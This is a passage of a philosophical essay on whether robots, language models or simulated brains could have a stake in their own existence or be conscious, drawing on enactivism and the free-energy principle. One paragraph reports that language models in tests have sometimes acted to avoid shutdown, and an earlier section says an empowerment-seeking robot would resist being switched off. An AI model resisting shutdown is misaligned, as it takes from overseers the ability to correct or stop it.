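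Suppose a robot on a grid can step in four directions and can always tell which square it is on. In the open, its four actions lead to four different results, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the steps run into walls and leave it where it is, so only three results are possible and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. A switched-off robot cannot affect anything, so its empowerment is zero. A robot that seeks empowerment will therefore avoid corners, and Guckelsberger and Salge expect that it would also resist being switched off.

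They treat zero empowerment as the robot's boundary of viability. A robot that keeps its empowerment above zero preserves its ability to keep doing so, and they take this circularity to be the kind of closed organisation that Varela described. But this process preserves an ability and doesn't produce any of the robot's parts. They grant that seeking empowerment does not by itself make an agent's existence precarious, and that switching off an ordinary robot does little harm. They add that a robot nobody switches on again will eventually decay, but this is also true of simple machines such as bicycles.

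Empowerment therefore gives a robot something like adaptivity, because the robot can detect that its options are narrowing and act before they are gone. It doesn't provide autonomy, but it might help a machine that already had to maintain itself, which is roughly the role Guckelsberger and Salge give it. Resistance to being switched off is therefore poor evidence of concern, since a simple rule about keeping options open would produce it.

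### Bodies that can break

In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed making robots easier to damage. Engineers usually protect a robot with a hard shell. Man and Damasio suggested soft materials full of sensors, so that the robot could detect pressure, heat or a tear anywhere in its body, and a controller designed above all to keep that body in working order. They expected such a machine to have an equivalent of feelings, because its perceptions would carry information about its own condition.

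Unlike Parisi's robot, theirs can detect real damage that may stop it from working, such as a tear in its skin, and can act before the damage spreads. It could meet the adaptivity requirement in a fairly strong form. But it would not be autonomous. It is fragile, because something can destroy it, but it is not precarious as an organism is, because it doesn't have to keep rebuilding itself and would last longer left in its box than at work.

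EcoBot-II, a self-feeding robot from the 2000s, carried microbes that turned biomass such as dead flies into electricity. Froese and Ziemke agree with its builders that this was a symbiosis of robot and microbes. Only the microbes metabolised, because the flies powered the robot without becoming part of it, just as petrol powers Jonas's engine without becoming part of the engine.

In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and their colleagues at Columbia University presented robots that take material into their bodies. The robots consist of motorised bars with magnets at the ends, and they can pick up more bars from their surroundings or from other robots and discard broken ones. The researchers call this "robot metabolism". One robot shaped like a tetrahedron added a bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two thirds faster downhill.

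The robot meets part of Jonas's objection, because the bars it takes in become part of it. The bars come from a workshop with their motors and batteries already inside, and an enactivist might object to this, but animals also take in components they cannot make. Humans, for example, have to get nine amino acids from food. The more serious problem is that the robot can go on existing unchanged without ever finding another bar. To be autonomous, it would have to wear out constantly and replace its parts itself, including the parts that do the replacing.

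### Made, but not by itself

Chemists may make something with a stake in its own survival before roboticists do. In 2025 Juan Pérez-Mercader's group at Harvard reported vesicles that assemble under green light from molecules unrelated to those of living cells, and that release material from which new vesicles form. But the experimenters provide the light and the ingredients, and the vesicles do nothing to secure either, so they lack the adaptivity that Di Paolo argued a self-producing system needs before anything can be at stake for it.

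Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki simulated a cell that constantly loses and repairs pieces of its membrane. When there is more raw material on one side, the membrane breaks and mends more often on the other, and the cell drifts towards the supply. It has no sensors or motors, and its movement comes directly from the process that maintains it. Froese and Ziemke regard this as a minimal model of how a system can have goals of its own, though the cell can't yet regulate its drifting. In 2009 they wrote that no one had created an artificial system that met both of their requirements.

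They also thought that no engineer could do so directly. They reasoned that if the identity has to be the system's own, a designer may set up the conditions in which it forms but must not shape the system itself. This seems too strict. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute designed a genome of 473 genes, synthesised it chemically and put it into an existing bacterium. The resulting cells grew and divided. People chose every gene, yet the cells make their own membranes and enzymes just as other bacteria do. They may have little adaptivity, but it would be odd to deny them concern because people wrote their genome, since no bacterium chooses its own genes.

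These cells are alive, so they don't show that something nonliving could have a stake. Tomczyk (2025), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that an autonomous agent need not be alive. She starts from three conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out in 2009. An agent must be a distinct individual, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by its own norms. The last condition explains why a person with Parkinson's disease is not the agent of a tremor, even though the tremor starts inside the body. None of the conditions mentions life, and Tomczyk thinks that a person and a smartphone, when closely coupled, can meet them as a single system that is not itself an organism.

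As she acknowledges, it meets them only because of the living person. If the phone breaks, only the person loses something. Her argument also depends on letting the observer decide where a system ends. In one case she discusses, a cat moves her newborn kitten closer to keep it warm. The kitten is not the agent of this movement, but if the observer counts the whole family as the system, the movement comes from within. That may be a useful way to study cats, but it is a poor guide to concern, because whether something matters to a kitten shouldn't depend on where an observer draws a line.

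Tomczyk also suggests that a wholly artificial agent, a case she otherwise leaves aside, would work just like an organism without being alive in the biological sense. Nothing in the enactivists' two requirements rules this out, and an enactivist who denied that such an agent had concern would have to add and defend a requirement about chemistry. Mossio and Bich (2017), who also base purpose on a closed organisation, consider it "highly unlikely" that such an organisation exists outside biology. That is a judgement about what non-living matter can do, and an engineer could prove it wrong by building a robot that has to keep making itself.

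## Whether a language model or a simulated brain could be conscious

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set the weights by training the model on an enormous amount of human writing. The model doesn't make its own chips or the disks that store its weights, so step 4 of the argument about computers, that they do not produce themselves, seems correct. Most of the dispute is about step 3, that consciousness requires the kind of concern that self-production brings.

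### What a language model lacks

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's three conditions for agency to language models. They find that a model isn't an individual in the required sense, because its activity doesn't produce it or even directly affect it. A bacterium that swims well gets the matter it is made of, but a model's weights stay the same however many questions it answers, and however well. The model also has no norms of its own, since its goals come from developers and users.

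They think the model only partly fails the requirement of being the source of its own activity. A bare model does nothing until someone sends it a prompt. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and gets by on notes and photographs. Developers now give models the equivalent of notes, along with plans, software tools and other models to work with. A model that works through a long task this way starts much more of its own activity than a chatbot does. Developers could also let it keep adjusting its weights based on its results, so that its activity would affect it, though it still would not be making itself.

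Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that an algorithm always acts on behalf of somebody else, whereas nobody gave an organism its goal of staying alive. Jaeger also thought that algorithms could not achieve general intelligence because they could not deal with common sense or ambiguity. That argument looks weaker now that models have passed several tests of common sense that researchers designed to be hard for them, as Barandiaran and Almendros report. Thompson has made a similar claim about intelligence. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Evan Thompson*, he and three colleagues published a letter in *Nature* in January 2025 entitled "Why AI will never be able to acquire human-level intelligence". Enactivists don't need to put such a limit on machine intelligence, because if they are right about concern, a model could outdo people at every intellectual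 task and still have nothing at stake.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, grant that AI systems, like other physical systems, need energy and have to get rid of waste. But electricity powers the chips without becoming part of them, just as petrol powers an engine without becoming part of it. If the power fails, the weights stay on the disk, and someone can run the model next year. People replace the chips, even if the model's earnings pay for the new ones. If that counts as the whole enterprise renewing itself, it still maintains the company rather than the model, which the company may well delete once it has a better one.

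In tests, language models have sometimes acted to avoid being shut down. Functionalists, who think that mental states depend on what a system does, may take this as some evidence that the model prefers to keep running, though its training could also explain the behavior. Enactivists think the model is imitating what people write about death, or protecting its chances of finishing an assigned task. Their explanation is at least as good, since a simple rule about keeping options open would make a robot resist being switched off.

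Bekkers and Ciaunica go further. They imagine a single plug that can power either an AI begging for its life or the incubator of a baby born at 36 weeks, and they conclude that one should unplug the AI. Few people would disagree about the baby, but Bekkers and Ciaunica's reason is that only self-producing life can be a subject. They define consciousness as being such a subject, which on their view continues through dreamless sleep. The AI is therefore not conscious by definition, but this leaves open whether it feels anything, which is what most people would want to know before deciding.

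### Storms and calculators

A simulated brain is a harder case. Suppose a computer simulates every neuron in a particular person's brain, along with a body, and the simulation talks and reasons as she does. Computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, implies that the simulation would be conscious if it ran the computation that makes her conscious.

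John Searle argued that simulating a brain need not produce consciousness, just as simulating a storm leaves nobody wet. But a simulated calculator does add, as a commenter points out in the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*. So the storm comparison should persuade only people who already think consciousness is more like rain than addition. Some theorists have looked to Karl Friston's free-energy principle for an independent reason to think this.

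### The free-energy principle

Living things stay within narrow limits. Bogotá gives the example of body temperature in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?* A person at 45 °C would probably die, so people are hardly ever that hot. Surprisal measures how improbable a state is, as the negative logarithm of its probability, and a system that keeps itself intact must keep its surprisal low.

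An organism can't calculate surprisal directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what its senses register. According to the principle, it behaves as if it were keeping down another quantity, variational free energy, which is never smaller than surprisal. Let *s* be what the senses register, *x* its hidden causes, *p* the organism's model of how causes produce sensations, and *q* its current guess about the causes. Then

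F = −ln p(s) + D[q(x) ‖ p(x | s)] ≥ −ln p(s)

D measures how far the guess is from the best guess the model allows, given *s*. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so F cannot fall below surprisal.

Suppose someone wakes up cold. On her model, the window has a one in ten chance of being open. An open window makes the room cold nine times out of ten, and a closed one makes it cold once in ten. The probability of a cold room is then 0.18, and its surprisal is about 1.71. If she keeps her initial guess of one in ten, her free energy is about 2.08. Given the cold, the window is as likely to be open as closed, and once perception brings her guess into line with this, her free energy falls to 1.71. Revising her guess further can't lower it, but she can act to change what she perceives. If she warms the room, she will feel warmth, which is much more probable on her model and has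 a surprisal of about 0.20.

None of this refers to feeling. Bogotá notes that when free-energy theorists call a system "sentient", they mean that it responds to sensory impressions. The mathematics even applies to two pendulums that synchronize, since one can describe each as inferring the other's state.

The principle also covers language models in a way, because developers train them to reduce the average surprisal of the next piece of text. The discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* includes the claim that anyone who accepts the principle should therefore think such models are more likely to be conscious. This overlooks that the model's surprisal is about text, while an organism's is about its own states. An organism that is often in improbable states dies, but bad predictions don't shorten the time a model lasts on disk.

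### From a beating heart to a conscious brain

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the principle to connect consciousness with life. His view, biological naturalism, is that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

Seth starts from the theory that what people perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals, which it corrects when its predictions fail. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, such as those from the heart, but these predictions serve more to control the body than to represent it accurately. For example, the brain predicts a healthy blood pressure and then acts to make the prediction true. Seth thinks emotions feel good or bad, while seeing a table mostly doesn't, because emotions are part of how the brain keeps the body alive.

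This regulation extends to individual neurons, since each one also has to keep itself intact. Some neurons may fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so that the same spike both sends a signal and helps maintain the cell. Finally, Seth argues that a cell maintaining itself and a brain reducing its prediction errors are both minimising free energy, and that this is in some physical sense the same process. If so, the prediction can't be separated from the living matter and run elsewhere.

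The earlier steps are more convincing. They explain well why the body features so heavily in human experience, but something with no body to regulate could have experiences of a different character. The last step has to rule this out, and Seth admits that physicists and philosophers still dispute what the equivalence means. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's conclusion but calls his reliance on prediction "probably a wrong turn". Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things.

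Seth doesn't rule out conscious machines, but he thinks they would have to be alive in some relevant sense. They would not have to be made of carbon. He describes an experiment from the 1990s in which Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure computer chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their parts were relative to the power supply, and others depended on room temperature. A silicon circuit's behavior can evidently depend on the particular piece of silicon. Conventional computing deliberately prevents this so that a program runs the same way on any machine.

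### The detour through the processor

Wanja Wiese's *Artificial consciousness* (2024) also starts from the free-energy principle but distinguishes conscious from non-conscious systems differently. Wiese grants functionalists that the right neural computation may be enough for consciousness, but asks whether a computer that simulates this computation also carries it out. Seth summarizes Wiese's answer as, roughly, that a system's computational dynamics must match its physical dynamics.

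Wiese holds that a conventional computer simulating a conscious system is not itself conscious, because its causal structure differs from a brain's. In a brain, one neuron acts on the next across a synapse. In the computer, two stored numbers represent the two neurons, and neither acts on the other. A processor fetches both, calculates a new value and writes it back, then does the same for the next pair. All the physical influences therefore run through the processor, even though the program describes neurons acting directly on each other.

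A functionalist can object that synapses have intermediaries too, since one neuron affects the next by releasing chemicals, and that the second stored number still depends reliably on the first, whatever route the influence takes. Wiese can answer that a synapse links two particular neurons, whereas the processor mediates every interaction in the simulation. This physical difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should determine whether a system feels anything, unless one already accepts the free-energy account of what a conscious system is.

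Wiese's criterion excludes computers with the usual separation of processor and memory. It is more permissive than Seth's view in that it doesn't exclude a chip whose physical parts influence one another in the same pattern as neurons. It also gives a reason, independent of step 3, to doubt that simulated brains are conscious.

### Whether the principle captures concern

In *Laying down a forking path* (2022), Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argued that enactivism conflicts with the free-energy principle, although both begin with systems that have to keep themselves going. On the usual version of the principle, an organism keeps returning to a fixed range of states, and a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket separates it from its surroundings. But an organism's history changes what it is. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly doesn't return to its old range of states, and a person who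 learns a trade acquires new ways of succeeding and failing. A Markov blanket is also only a pattern of statistical independence among variables, whereas a cell membrane is something the cell has to make.

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, think it is too early to give up on combining enactivism with the free-energy principle. Enactivists have no mathematical model of their theory of why things matter to an organism, and free-energy theorists, who have the mathematics, have no such theory. Kiverstein and colleagues distinguish pendulums from systems that choose actions by the free energy they expect, as a simulated bacterium did when it learned to swim up a chemical gradient. They suggest that such systems may never settle into one fixed pattern, which would allow them to have a history, though they admit that nobody has yet built the models to show it.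 Bogotá adds that a newer version of the principle describes a system's path over time and doesn't assume a steady state.

This may answer the objection about history, but it doesn't turn the mathematics into a theory of concern, because the same equations fit both a bacterium that dies when it fails and a simulated bacterium that doesn't. Di Paolo and colleagues say they have no proof that the theories can never be combined. But if concern has to come from the enactivist half of the combination, the principle can't be used to show that computers lack concern.

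### Metabolism without the free-energy principle

The computer scientists Mark Bishop and Slawomir Nasuto do not rely on the principle. In *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), they argue that computation is a description that an observer applies to a physical process, as a map describes a landscape, whereas consciousness is a feature of the process itself. They think this process is a self-maintaining metabolism. Nasuto and other researchers once let a culture of living rat neurons steer a small robot, and saw no sign that the system understood anything. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that neural tissue is not enough without the metabolic organisation of a whole organism. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because a dish of neurons also lacks many other things that a rat's brain has.

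Ryota Kanai objects that a machine's causal organisation, unlike a map, doesn't depend on an observer. Bishop and Nasuto reply that someone still has to say which machines have the *right* organisation, and that this picks out an abstract type. But "self-maintaining metabolism" is also an abstract type, one that includes both bacteria and whales. If metabolism can be an abstract type without depending on an observer, so can causal organisation.

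Bishop and Nasuto say it would be dogmatic to rule out artificial consciousness, but this fits badly with another of their arguments. The biologist Robert Rosen held that an organism is closed, in the sense that whatever produces something within it is also produced within it. Bishop and Nasuto cite work by Rosen and his student Aloisius Louie as proof that this closure is all or nothing, and that nobody can reach it by adding mechanical parts. If so, it is hard to see how an engineer could build a conscious machine. However, an all-or-nothing result can sometimes be reached by adding parts. An arch either stands or doesn't, and masons build it one stone at a time, using scaffolding. Life presumably began when non-living chemicals came to form a closed network.

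Rosen also claimed, as Frank recalls in *Why organisms are more than machines*, that no computer simulation can fully capture such a system. If he was right, an exact simulation of a brain is impossible. Others dispute his claim, and in 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart published a computable expression of Rosen's closure.

### Replacing neurons one by one

Functionalists object to step 3 with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. Her behaviour never changes. If her consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. If it faded, she would go on describing vivid colours while seeing hardly any. David Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that she would stay conscious, even though her new brain doesn't rebuild itself.

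According to Seth, Ned Block replies that this argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on the material, hers would fade during the operation, and she might not notice, since people don't always notice changes in their experience. Godfrey-Smith instead denies that the silicon parts could do the same job as neurons. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals in the brain by diffusing through cell membranes. Rosa Cao points out that silicon neurons would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places.

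Godfrey-Smith's answer is the stronger one, but it concerns what engineers can build. According to a Sorbonne Université lecture handout, he rejects the idea that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and yet differ in consciousness. That seems right, but the enactivist can accept it, because a neuron rebuilds itself, and a replacement that didn't would not do all the same things inside. The woman in the story also keeps her living body. She still has to eat, so she still has something at stake, and an enactivist could agree that she stays conscious. The story would count against step 3 only if the surgeons replaced the rest of her too, and intuitions about that case are much less firm.

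### Metabolism as life support

Another reply to step 3 is that metabolism merely keeps the brain running. On this view, a brain needs glucose as a computer needs electricity, and only the computation matters for consciousness. Seth calls this "myopic" because signalling and self-maintenance are so closely linked in a neuron. Bishop and Nasuto give the example of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Neurons also release ATP as a signal, and outside the cell it breaks down into adenosine, which slows neural firing. A neuron's behaviour therefore depends partly on how much energy the surrounding tissue has been using.

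This refutes the simple picture in which the brain's energy supply is separate from its signaling. But a functionalist can add ATP and adenosine to the simulation, because if metabolism affects thought by carrying signals, the signals may be what matters. To resist this, an enactivist has to say that metabolism matters beyond its effects on firing because it gives the organism something to lose. This repeats step 3, which the biology of ATP doesn't support.

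A functionalist could go on to simulate the whole metabolism and deny step 4. Inside the simulation, cells build membranes and die if they stop, so perhaps the simulated person does produce herself. A related suggestion is that a simulated storm would feel wet to someone inside the simulation. Seth points out that this assumes there is someone inside to feel it, which is the point at issue. The simulated metabolism also doesn't keep anything physical in existence. The computer can store a starving cell as easily as a healthy one, and a programmer can restore a dead cell by changing a few numbers.

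Ron Chrisley accepts for the sake of argument that computation alone is not enough for consciousness. He compares it to a McLaren, which can't win a Grand Prix without a driver and a pit crew, though McLarens do win. Computation could likewise be an essential part of a conscious machine that also had whatever else consciousness requires. Chrisley's reply denies none of the argument's steps but limits what follows from them. Step 4 would not apply to a machine that ran programs and also rebuilt its own body. Bishop and Nasuto accept this, but insist that any consciousness it had would come entirely from the physical processes.

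### What evolved with life

Every creature that people confidently call conscious is alive, and Seth thinks this makes biological naturalism no more speculative than functionalism. Functionalists reply that consciousness may have evolved in living things without requiring life. For millions of years only living things flew under their own power, but aeroplanes can do so too, because flight needs lift and thrust but no metabolism. This reply also denies step 3, and it succeeds against anyone who relies only on the known cases of consciousness. It doesn't show that consciousness is like flight, however. Engineers could see that an aeroplane was flying, whereas there is no agreed way to check whether a machine feels anything.

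Bishop and Nasuto use an argument from Natesh Ganesh against functionalists. In every clear case of consciousness, the relevant computation and the relevant physical conditions occur together, so the cases can't show that the computation is enough for consciousness. By the same reasoning, these cases don't show that metabolism is necessary either.
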